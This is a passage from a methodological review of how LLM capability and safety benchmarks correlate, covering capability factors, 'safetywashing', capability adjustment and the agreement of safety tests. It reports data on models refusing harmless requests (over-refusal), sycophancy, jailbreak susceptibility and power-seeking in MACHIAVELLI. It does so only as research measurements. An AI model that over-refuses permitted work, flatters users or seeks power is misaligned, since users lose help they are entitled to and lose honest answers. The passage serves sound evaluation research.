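Researchers have looked for a capability factor in several collections of scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used HELM results for GPT-3 and other models of its generation. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used scores from the public leaderboard of the model repository Hugging Face. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, focused on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

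For newer models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 major releases between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had scores on all five benchmarks in the main analysis. The table also includes the two large leaderboard analyses from the previous section.

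| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | Three correlated factors with 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | General factor with 66%, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First component with nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | One dominant factor in raw scores, two large ones in transformed scores |
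| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Confirmatory factor analysis of single questions | Bifactor model preferred |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component with 90% |

The percentages are hard to compare because the first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests. If all the tests correlate at 0.5, the first component explains 60% of the variance with five tests but 52% with 27. Even with five unrelated tests, it explains at least 20%. The average correlation between tests is a fairer comparison, and it was 0.56 for Burnell and colleagues, 0.64 for Kearns, 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac, and 0.82 for Krakauer. According to Ilić and Gignac, tests of human cognitive abilities typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

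Capability scores correlate strongly, but it is less clear whether explaining them takes more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues found three: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Their sample had only 29 models, and the fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, both far outside the conventional limits. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way. The factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, which is consistent with a general factor above them.

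Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor above four narrower ones, but that model gave impossible negative variances. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model also fitted badly. They settled on a bifactor model and let the residuals of three pairs of tests correlate, which gave a CFI of 0.98. Because they chose this structure after seeing the data, the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it beforehand.

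Method variance is also a worry, because nine of the twelve tests consisted of questions from MMLU, one large multiple-choice exam. Three composites of MMLU subjects, one mostly about ethics and law, one about health and one miscellaneous, correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Those correlations seem implausibly high for knowledge of subjects as different as law and medicine. Ilić and Gignac say their narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor.

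All ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed had loadings above 0.76, but these too were popular tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The researchers also gave a smaller set of models a visual puzzle, adapted from a human intelligence test, in which the model picks the missing piece of a pattern. Puzzle scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. This estimate is very imprecise because it is based on at most ten models. Still, a factor shared by popular benchmarks doesn't necessarily extend to everything a model can do.

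### Ability, model size or the choice of models

Researchers disagree more about what the capability factor is. Ilić and Gignac interpret theirs as a general ability but leave open whether it is closer to intelligence or to achievement, meaning expertise picked up in training. Kearns suspects such factors mostly reflect model size. The factors could also be a side effect of pooling weak old models with strong new ones. These explanations can overlap, since more training computation may give a model a general ability that raises all its scores.

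Burnell and colleagues' results fit the size account rather well. The logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with their comprehension factor, 0.49 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. If size were all that the factors had in common, each pair should correlate at the product of these numbers:

| Pair of factors | Expected from size alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.34 | 0.43 |
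| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Language modelling and reasoning | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Size could therefore account for most of the agreement among those 29 models. It accounts for less in larger samples. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size accounted for 29% of its variance, and most of the improvement with size came below about 10 billion parameters. In Kearns's analysis of raw scores, size accounted for 47% of the variance in the dominant factor.

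Kearns also built what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several latent capabilities, and these determine the scores. To test it, Kearns hid one of the 19 reasoning tasks at a time, estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden task to predict the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components, and 1.16 using the structured model. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, but both predict far better than size, so a model's results on other tasks evidently contain a lot of information beyond its parameter count.

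Parameter count is a crude measure, though, because a small model can train on an enormous amount of text. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, takes both into account, and a common estimate of it is 6 × parameters × words of training text (strictly, word fragments). Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, the first component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

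capability ≈ θ log C + ν.

Here C is the training compute, and the slope θ and intercept ν depend on the model family. The fit was close (R² above 0.9), but two models with equal compute can differ in capability because the families have different lines.

Capability scores depend on training choices as well as size. In Hardy and colleagues' bifactor model, every tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 on its latent scale and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, by 0.52. The factors specific to the other five benchmarks hardly changed with size. But models with a chat template, which is a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 higher on the factor for instruction following and 1.03 lower on the factor for a test of informal reasoning. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues had earlier found that instruction tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44)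 and worse language modelling (−0.50). After the initial training, developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal might well depend less on size than knowledge does.

Krakauer looked at the effect of pooling models from different years. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing the time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. So models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on others, and the factor doesn't just reflect progress over time.

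Krakauer also found that the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are starting to specialise, but warns that the data can't confirm it. The last group has only four models, and four unrelated tests scored on four models would give a first component with roughly 60% of the variance by chance, so 64% is no evidence either way. When Krakauer analysed the old and new models together, the share stayed above 90%.

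Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. The ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven of them were negative. Krakauer interprets this to mean that the general factor had been masking specialised skills. But the average had to be about this low, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. The pairs that remained positive could still be informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

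None of these studies shows that one ability causes the scores. Krakauer points out that overlapping training data or developers optimising for the same benchmarks could produce the same correlations. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, adds that most benchmark makers seem not to assume a common cause, and instead treat their questions as a sample of everything that a skill covers. To study robustness, we can use a capability composite, one number summarising a model's scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, as a yardstick whether or not it corresponds to a single ability.

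### Safety benchmarks against a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used such a measure to test whether safety benchmarks capture anything besides capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. If a benchmark mostly follows capability, a developer can improve its "safety" score just by training a bigger model.

They first ran a set of models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as logic, common sense, medicine and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1. They then computed the first principal component of the results. A model's capability score is the sum of its twelve rescaled results, each multiplied by the benchmark's weight in that component. The component explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models. The chat models' capability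 scores ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to at least 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated Spearman's ρ between safety and capability scores, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They also correlated safety scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. The average correlation among the capability benchmarks, 0.675, is a guide to what counts as high.

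The table gives a selection of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | ρ with capability | ρ with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| AdvGLUE | Answers language questions correctly despite typos, rewording and distracting text | 0.66 | 0.69 |
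| AdvGLUE++ | Does so when the changed words come from stronger attacks | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks that append an optimised string of characters | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreak templates written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another language model | −0.43 | −0.23 |
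| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely capture capability or compute. Most of these consist of questions with right answers. For example, TruthfulQA was designed to detect a tendency to repeat falsehoods, but it ranks models much as an ordinary exam would. Burnell and colleagues' earlier results also fit this conclusion, since TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias, had among the highest loadings on their reasoning factor.

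In the table, robustness to typos and rewording rises with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks, if anything, falls. However, AdvGLUE scores a model on whether it answers the altered questions correctly, not on whether its answer stayed the same, so a model loses the point even if it would also have got the original question wrong. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the original questions had a 0.62 correlation with capability, so the alterations barely changed the correlation. Isolating robustness would require comparing each model's answers before and after the alterations.

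The negative correlations for jailbreaks are too small to show that more capable models resist jailbreaks less. With 26 independent models, chance would often produce correlations of up to about 0.39 in either direction, and these models are not independent. Some weak models may also have seemed robust because they couldn't write anything harmful enough to count as a successful jailbreak. It is safer to conclude only that jailbreak resistance did not improve with capability.

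Capability correlates at 0.66 with AdvGLUE scores and at −0.43 with TAP scores, which counts against the idea that robustness scores go together because capable models do better at everything. If AdvGLUE and TAP had nothing in common except capability, their scores would correlate at about 0.66 × −0.43 = −0.28, so any positive correlation between them would need another explanation.

Sycophancy and WMDP show that the size of a correlation matters more than its sign when deciding what a test measures. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and Ren and colleagues count wrong answers as safe. They are right that such a benchmark is not prone to safetywashing, because a bigger model won't improve the score, but the score is still very largely an inverted measure of capability. Like the strictness factor in the first section, a factor that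 ran through both WMDP and TruthfulQA would therefore be no use as a measure of general safety.

How a test is scored can make the difference between following capability and not. Calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, is a clear case. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. In general,

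Brier score = calibration error² + refinement,

where the refinement term shrinks as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. Among chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, and calibration error on its own at only 0.20. A researcher who wants a measure of safety that doesn't follow capability can sometimes get one by changing the formula, without writing a single new question.

Rank correlations don't measure how far scores move. If a benchmark score rose from 0.50 to 0.53 between the weakest model and the strongest, ρ could be 1, even though capability had barely improved safety. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online post about the paper, one of the paper's authors agreed that such a benchmark needn't lead to safetywashing, since work aimed at safety might raise the score far more than capability does. A benchmark that produced random numbers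 would also have a low correlation with capability, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

Later work supports the capability factor that Ren and colleagues relied on, but Kearns's results suggest that one number may not capture all of it. The six 2025 models in the first section were all leading models from their developers, yet their HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, which is consistent with jailbreak resistance being largely separate from capability. BenchMIRT, a factor model discussed in a later section, also has a separate safety dimension. The correlations for individual benchmarks are more likely to have changed since Ren and colleagues measured them on models from 2024 and earlier. They recommend measuring the correlations again whenever developers adopt new training techniques, and they suspect that some older adversarial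 benchmarks measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer do.

### Adjusting for capability

Ren and colleagues correlated each safety benchmark with capability, but a general robustness factor concerns the correlations between robustness tests. For this we need the partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two tests would correlate among models of equal capability. If the tests are x and y and capability is z, it is

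r(xy given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

The numerator subtracts the correlation that capability alone would produce, and the denominator rescales the result because scores on each test have less variance once capability is held fixed.

Suppose two robustness tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.7 with capability. Capability alone would make them correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the partial correlation is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. A raw correlation of 0.5 looks like respectable evidence for a common robustness trait, but here almost nothing is left of it. (Researchers have made the same kind of adjustment for agent-safety tests, which have their own section below.)

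Adjusting for capability can also increase a correlation. AdvGLUE and TAP have correlations of 0.66 and −0.43 with capability. If they didn't correlate with each other at all, their partial correlation would be about 0.42. Among equally capable models, those that cope better with typos would also tend to resist more jailbreaks. The raw scores would hide this because more capable models tend to do better on AdvGLUE and worse on TAP. Ren and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two tests, so we can't tell whether this happens, but a weak raw correlation between two kinds of robustness doesn't rule out a common trait.

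Adjusting for an imperfect measure of capability doesn't fully remove capability's effect on test scores. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.7 with true capability and share nothing else, so that they correlate at 0.49 with each other. If our capability composite correlates at 0.9 with true capability, each test will correlate with the composite at only 0.63, and the partial correlation between the tests will be 0.15 instead of zero. Across many tests, these remaining correlations could look like a weak robustness factor. The same can happen if capability has several dimensions and the composite reflects only one. For example, two robustness tests that both involve reading long documents might still correlate after adjustment, because a composite made mostly of mathematics and trivia doesn't remove differences in reading.

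### When adjustment removes real safety

One objection to adjusting safety scores for capability is that some safety depends on capability, so the adjustment removes it. To refuse a request for nerve agent instructions disguised as a scene in a novel, a model has to understand what the scene would reveal. If better understanding makes a model refuse more of these requests, users benefit from a real improvement in safety. Ren and colleagues accept that safety and capability are intertwined. They say more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but could also do more harm if misused.

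The formula gives the same 0.02 whether both robustness tests only measure capability or capability really does make models more robust in both ways. In the second case, it would be wrong to conclude that the safer-looking models aren't safer. The 0.02 does suggest that the tests have little in common besides capability, so a separate robustness trait isn't needed to explain why they agree.

Developers with the most compute may also do the most safety training. Capability would then partly be a proxy for safety training, and adjusting for capability would remove some of that training's effect. Suppose safety training produces a robustness trait that correlates at 0.8 with capability, and two tests each have a loading of 0.9 on the trait. The tests will correlate at 0.81 with each other and 0.72 with capability. Adjusting for capability will lower the correlation between the tests to about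 0.61, which makes the trait look weaker than it is but doesn't hide it completely.

The trait has to be almost indistinguishable from capability for adjusting for capability to remove nearly all of the correlation between the tests. In the example with a partial correlation of 0.02, a single trait that affected both scores equally would need a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, on each test. For each test to correlate at 0.7 with capability, the trait would then need a correlation of 0.99 with capability. Such a trait might exist, with its own mechanism inside the models, but nobody could find it by comparing the models' scores. Finding it would require changing a model's robustness without changing its capability, or the other way round, and measuring the effect on both tests.

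Whether to adjust safety scores for capability depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model for a hospital should look at the unadjusted scores, since it makes no difference to the patients why the model is robust. A developer claiming that a new safety technique works should show an improvement over what capability alone would predict. Anyone claiming that a general robustness factor exists needs the adjusted correlations, preferably alongside the raw ones, so that readers can see how much the adjustment changes them.

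Ren and colleagues doubt that convention alone will keep people adjusting for capability. They report that early research on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted back to ones that didn't. They prefer benchmarks designed not to follow capability. In the published version of the paper, they argue that safety research should prioritize metrics that do not correlate highly with scale, because problems that bigger models solve anyway need less attention from safety researchers. That is a sensible way to divide up research effort, but a poor rule for deciding what belongs in a safety score, because a model that stops making dangerous mistakes as it gets more capable has still become safer in that respect.

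## Whether tests of the same concept agree: the comparison of 56 benchmarks

If models have a general robustness trait, tests of any one kind of robustness should at least agree with each other. Desai and colleagues ran the broadest check on whether benchmarks with the same purpose agree, testing 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Their evidence on robustness is mainly about refusal, including refusal of jailbreaks, because they didn't analyse any tests of typos, rewordings or injected instructions. But their results on what makes two tests agree are relevant to every kind of robustness.

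### Models, benchmarks and labels

The models came from 31 families. The open ones ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the closed ones included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o1. Each model answered up to 1,000 items per benchmark, with no worked examples in the prompt. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human graders or more than one turn of conversation, which excluded most tests of agents.

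Desai and colleagues then dropped eight of the 56 benchmarks because the rankings were unreliable. Four were saturated, with the best model less than 5% of the score range above the median model. The other four had a formatting problem, which the team found by comparing their own scores with HELM's for three models that both had tested. They dropped a free-text benchmark if their scores put the three models in a different order than HELM's did.

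In bAbI, one of these benchmarks, the prompt told models to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction and answered "west" got no credit, and 47 models scored zero on all 52 questions. Three models are few for such a comparison, so it could have missed subtler formatting problems. Of the 48 remaining benchmarks, 17 measure capability and 31 measure safety.

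To decide which benchmarks should agree, Desai and colleagues gave each one a concept label. They used HELM's category where there was one. Otherwise they took a short phrase from the paper that introduced the benchmark and grouped similar phrases. For example, a benchmark described as a "content safety dataset" and another described as a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" both got the label "safety detection". The capability labels are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The safety labels are refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

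Some of these labels cover very different things. "Unsafe behaviour" includes both WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge and a test of sycophancy. "Bias" includes Discrim-Eval, which rewards a model for treating demographic groups alike, and a test of "difference awareness", which rewards it for treating them differently where the context calls for it. A model that always treats groups alike could do well on the first and badly on the second, so we shouldn't expect all the bias tests to agree.

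### Two measures of agreement

For the first measure, Desai and colleagues computed the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between every pair of benchmarks, then averaged it separately over pairs that share a concept and pairs that don't. This is a looser version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison, because nobody had measured every concept by every method.

The second measure uses individual responses, and it covers the 37 benchmarks that mark each response simply as right or wrong. Desai and colleagues used a simpler item response model than the one in the first section, with no discrimination parameter:

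P = σ(θ − b).

As the section on counting factors described, they compared a version with one θ for both benchmarks and a version with a separate θ for each. The measure is the gain in held-out prediction:

ΔAUC = AUC with separate traits − AUC with one shared trait.

A ΔAUC near zero means that one trait predicts the responses about as well as two.

Suppose model X has θ = 2 on a jailbreak test and θ = 0 on a privacy test, and model Y has the reverse. If the tests measure separate traits, the predicted probability of a safe response to a jailbreak item with difficulty 1 is 0.73 for X and 0.27 for Y. With a single shared trait, both models would have θ of about 1 and the same predicted probability, 0.5.

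Even so, ΔAUC tends to be small. Both versions also estimate how difficult each item is, and difficulty alone predicts many of the responses. A value of 0.03 therefore means little until we compare it with the values for other pairs:

| Pair of benchmarks | Mean ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
| A reasoning test and a knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two tests of the same capability concept | 0.012 |
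| An ethics test and a capability test | 0.012 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| An unsafe-behaviour test and a capability test | 0.016 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| Two tests of the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Desai and colleagues give very narrow confidence intervals for these numbers, such as 0.0319 to 0.0326 for two tests of the same safety concept. But they resampled only the questions and kept the same 53 models, so the intervals leave out the larger uncertainty that comes from the choice of models.

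### Where safety tests disagree

Tests of the same safety concept agree less than tests of the same capability concept. The average rank correlation within a concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety, and many pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias tests had correlations near or below zero. The item-level results also show less agreement within safety concepts, where the mean ΔAUC was 0.032, compared with 0.012 within capability concepts.

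However, refusal tests contribute less to this than the averages suggest. Pairs of refusal tests have a mean ΔAUC of 0.021, not much more than pairs of reasoning tests. For the safety average to reach 0.032, pairs of tests for bias, ethics, safety detection and unsafe behaviour must average about 0.04 if every concept counts equally, or about 0.08 if every pair of benchmarks does. So the study is better evidence against a single trait of "bias" or "unsafe behaviour" than against a single trait of refusing harmful requests.

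Capability tests have the opposite problem, since they correlate with each other whatever their labels. If summarization is left out, two tests of the same capability concept correlate no more strongly on average than two tests of different concepts. Giving two tests separate traits helps slightly less when one measures reasoning and the other knowledge (0.011) than when both measure reasoning (0.016). These results don't support treating reasoning and knowledge as separate traits.

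The labels may partly explain this. Desai and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of common-sense inference, as reasoning, and OpenbookQA, modelled on open-book exams, as knowledge. Burnell and colleagues had classified HellaSwag as domain knowledge and OpenbookQA as common-sense reasoning. If researchers disagree about which tests belong to which concept, even two distinct abilities could look the same in a comparison of labels.

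Summarization was distinct from the other capability concepts, but its two benchmarks are the only ones scored by ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference summary. The result could reflect differences in how well models summarize or in how closely their wording matches the reference, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, though the average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04. The privacy and unsafe-behaviour correlations were strongly negative, so Desai and colleagues reversed those scores before fitting the item models. The stronger correlations with capability tests agree with the results for ETHICS and WMDP in the previous section. Using one trait for an ethics test and a capability test can worsen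 prediction less than using one trait for two typical tests of the same safety concept.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Of all pairs of concepts, refusal and over-refusal had the highest ΔAUC, at 0.062. Their rank correlation averaged −0.42, with higher scores being better on both, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

The high ΔAUC doesn't establish that there are two traits, since a single trait of strictness would also produce a high ΔAUC, for the reason given in the section on counting factors. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores to avoid this problem. If ΔAUC stayed high after the over-refusal scores were reversed in the same way, that would be much better evidence for two traits.

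The correlation suggests that models differ in more than strictness. Its square is about 0.18, so a model's rank on a typical refusal test accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in its rank on a typical over-refusal test. Some of the remaining variance is noise, but much of it could come from some models being better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The scoring could also produce some of the negative correlation. Suppose a model answers borderline requests with a long warning and a little information. A judge that counts such replies as refusals will raise the model's refusal score and lower its over-refusal score. To check whether the results depended on the judge, Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with Llama 3.3 70B instead of Qwen3 30B, and the correlation changed from −0.42 to −0.48. The correlation is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk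 of one judge, although both judges might score these partial refusals the same way.

### Tests that agree because of their design

Desai and colleagues looked at the effect of method in two smaller sets of benchmarks. The first consisted of bias tests with separate scores for race and gender. If "gender bias" is a trait, a model's gender score on BBQ, a question-answering test of social stereotypes, should agree more with its gender score on DecodingTrust, a different benchmark, than with its race score on BBQ.

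The results went the other way. The average correlation between scores from the same benchmark for different groups was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between scores from different benchmarks for the same group. Since no correlation can exceed 1, two benchmarks measuring bias against the same group must correlate at 0.28 or less on average. If scores for different groups correlated because bias is a general trait, so that models biased about race are also biased about gender, then different benchmarks should agree as well, and they mostly don't.

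The second set contained the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests. Some were multiple-choice, some compared free-text answers with a key, and some used an LLM judge. Desai and colleagues used a partial Mantel test to separate the effects of concept and format. This test treats each pair of benchmarks as one observation and regresses the pair's correlation on whether the two share a concept and whether they share a format. The pairs aren't independent, because each benchmark appears in many of them, so the test shuffles whole benchmarks to estimate what chance would produce.

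| How the formats were divided | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer key or LLM judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three formats, the coefficients for concept and format are both clearly above zero, and the format coefficient is twice as large. With only two formats, concept no longer helps predict which tests agree. Agreement between refusal tests seems to result mostly from the use of LLM judges.

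This conclusion depends heavily on one benchmark. Nine of the ten refusal tests use a judge, and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension tests do, so "uses a judge" and "tests refusal" are nearly the same variable. Of the 190 benchmark pairs, 155 share both concept and format (in the two-way division) or neither. Only nine pairs share a concept but not a format, and all nine include the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, a safety benchmark.

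Desai and colleagues found that this test groups with other multiple-choice tests and not with the judged refusal tests. The format could be responsible, but picking a safe option from a list is also a different task from refusing a harmful request. A model might recognise the right option and still write a phishing email when asked. Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast among ethics tests. Scores on ETHICS rise with capability, but more capable models tend to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which scores power-seeking and harmful behaviour in text adventure games (correlations of −0.46 to −0.53). They suggest that ETHICS measures knowledge and MACHIAVELLI measures propensities, but caution against relying on such distinctions without testing them.

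Two other facts suggest that the use of judges is not the main reason refusal tests agree. The nine judged tests use five different judges, including classifiers built specially for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. All three over-refusal tests also use a judge, but they correlate negatively with the refusal tests. If judged tests agreed simply because judges tend to score some models' replies higher, refusal and over-refusal scores should rise together.

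To settle the question, researchers would need several multiple-choice refusal tests and several judge-scored reasoning tests. Until then, the format result is a good reason to distrust a factor found only in judged tests, but weak evidence that judges create the factor. The result for bias tests is more convincing, because each of those benchmarks measures more than one target and each target appears in more than one benchmark.

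### Why BBQ behaves like a reasoning test

Desai and colleagues also developed a way to check whether a single benchmark has the wrong label. For a benchmark with a current label and a proposed one, they compute

relabelling statistic = mean |ρ| with tests of the proposed concept − mean |ρ| with other tests of the current concept.

The vertical bars denote absolute values, so a strong negative correlation counts as much as a strong positive one. A positive result favours the new label. Relabelling BBQ accuracy from bias to reasoning gave 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

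In half of the BBQ benchmark's questions, a passage mentions two people and the model is asked which of them is strong, or bad with technology. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may choose one of them because of a stereotype, or because it is bad at noticing what a passage leaves out. In the other half, the passage contains the answer, and the model has to find it.

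Accuracy on the second half, where the passage contains the answer, largely measures reading comprehension. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which presents a Filipino version of the benchmark, points out that high accuracy on this half shows good comprehension, but low accuracy doesn't necessarily show bias. Ren and colleagues measured the halves separately. Among chat models, accuracy correlated with capability at 0.77 when the passage contained the answer and at −0.37 when it didn't.

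Desai and colleagues average the two halves, which can hide the behaviour that BBQ was meant to detect. Suppose one model always replies that there isn't enough information, and another answers correctly when the passage contains the answer but follows a stereotype when it doesn't. Each gets one half entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so both score 50%. *BBQ* (2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, therefore also defines a bias score, which measures how far a model's answers lean towards the stereotype. It says that accuracy and the bias score reflect different behaviours.

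Other researchers had reached the same conclusion about BBQ accuracy using different methods. In Burnell and colleagues' factor analysis, BBQ had a loading of 1.01 on the reasoning factor and almost none on the other two. (Loadings can slightly exceed 1 when factors correlate.) They suggest that a model has to reason about the question instead of relying on stored associations. But two InstructGPT models scored above 3 on that factor, and none of the other 27 models scored much above 1, so those two may have inflated the loading.

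Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) provides newer evidence that doesn't depend on those models. It fitted a multidimensional item response model to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with the general reasoning dimension and at −0.06 with the safety dimension. All the models were released by March 2025, so these results don't show how BBQ behaves with the latest ones.

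The mislabelling matters in practice because developers often use BBQ accuracy to report on bias. Desai and colleagues found that, of the bias benchmarks in their collection, BBQ was the only one reported at the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two reported for Claude Opus 4.6. If a new model scores higher on BBQ than its predecessor, the developer may have reduced the model's reliance on stereotypes or may only have improved its reading comprehension.

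A good bias test could fail the relabelling test because bias tests agree so poorly with each other. If a good bias test correlated at 0.35 with reasoning tests and at 0.20 with a collection of poor bias tests, the statistic would be 0.15, the same as for BBQ. The case against BBQ accuracy is still strong because the questions themselves, Ren and colleagues' split and two factor models all support it.

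The evidence on DecodingTrust's fairness test is weaker. That test gives a model a person's attributes, has it predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year, and penalizes differences in predictions between groups. Its statistic for moving from bias to knowledge was 0.14, perhaps because a model that knows more about real income gaps produces larger differences. But Desai and colleagues chose this hypothesis after seeing the correlations in the same data, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

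As a control, they tried to relabel OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, as a test of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The statistics were between −0.62 and −0.52, so the method doesn't relabel every safety test as a capability test.

### Capability, item models and concepts with many parts

The main results hold for both older and newer models:

| Result | All 53 models | 27 models from before October 2024 | 26 later models |
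|---|---|---|---|
| Capability correlations within a concept, minus safety ones | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Correlation of refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Same bias benchmark, minus same group | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Coefficient for a shared judge, minus shared concept | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Relabelling BBQ accuracy as reasoning | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance, because each group has only about 26 models, many of them related. But old, weak models alone clearly don't explain the overall pattern.

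Desai and colleagues didn't control for general capability, and they list this as a limitation. Doing so would probably not separate reasoning tests from knowledge tests. If all the tests correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.75 with capability, the correlation between any two tests after controlling for capability is about 0.09, so tests with the same label still agree no better than tests with different labels. The adjustment could separate the two groups only if some tests depend on capability more than others. It could matter more for safety tests, because some correlate strongly with capability and others hardly at all.

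A more serious problem is that the item model has no discrimination parameter, so it assumes that a given rise in θ has the same effect on every item. Suppose two tests measure the same trait, but one separates models twice as sharply as the other. Models might range from −2 to 2 on the first test and from −1 to 1 on the second. No single set of θ values fits both, so giving each test its own θ values will improve prediction even though there is only one trait. Spagliardi and colleagues note that discrimination varies widely across safety benchmarks, so this may explain some of the higher ΔAUC within safety concepts.

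Unequal discrimination could also explain why the two measures conflict on some pairs. CALM, a bias test, and EntityMatching, a reasoning test, have a fairly high rank correlation of 0.57, but their ΔAUC of 0.063 is as large as the average for refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues report both numbers and don't treat either as decisive.

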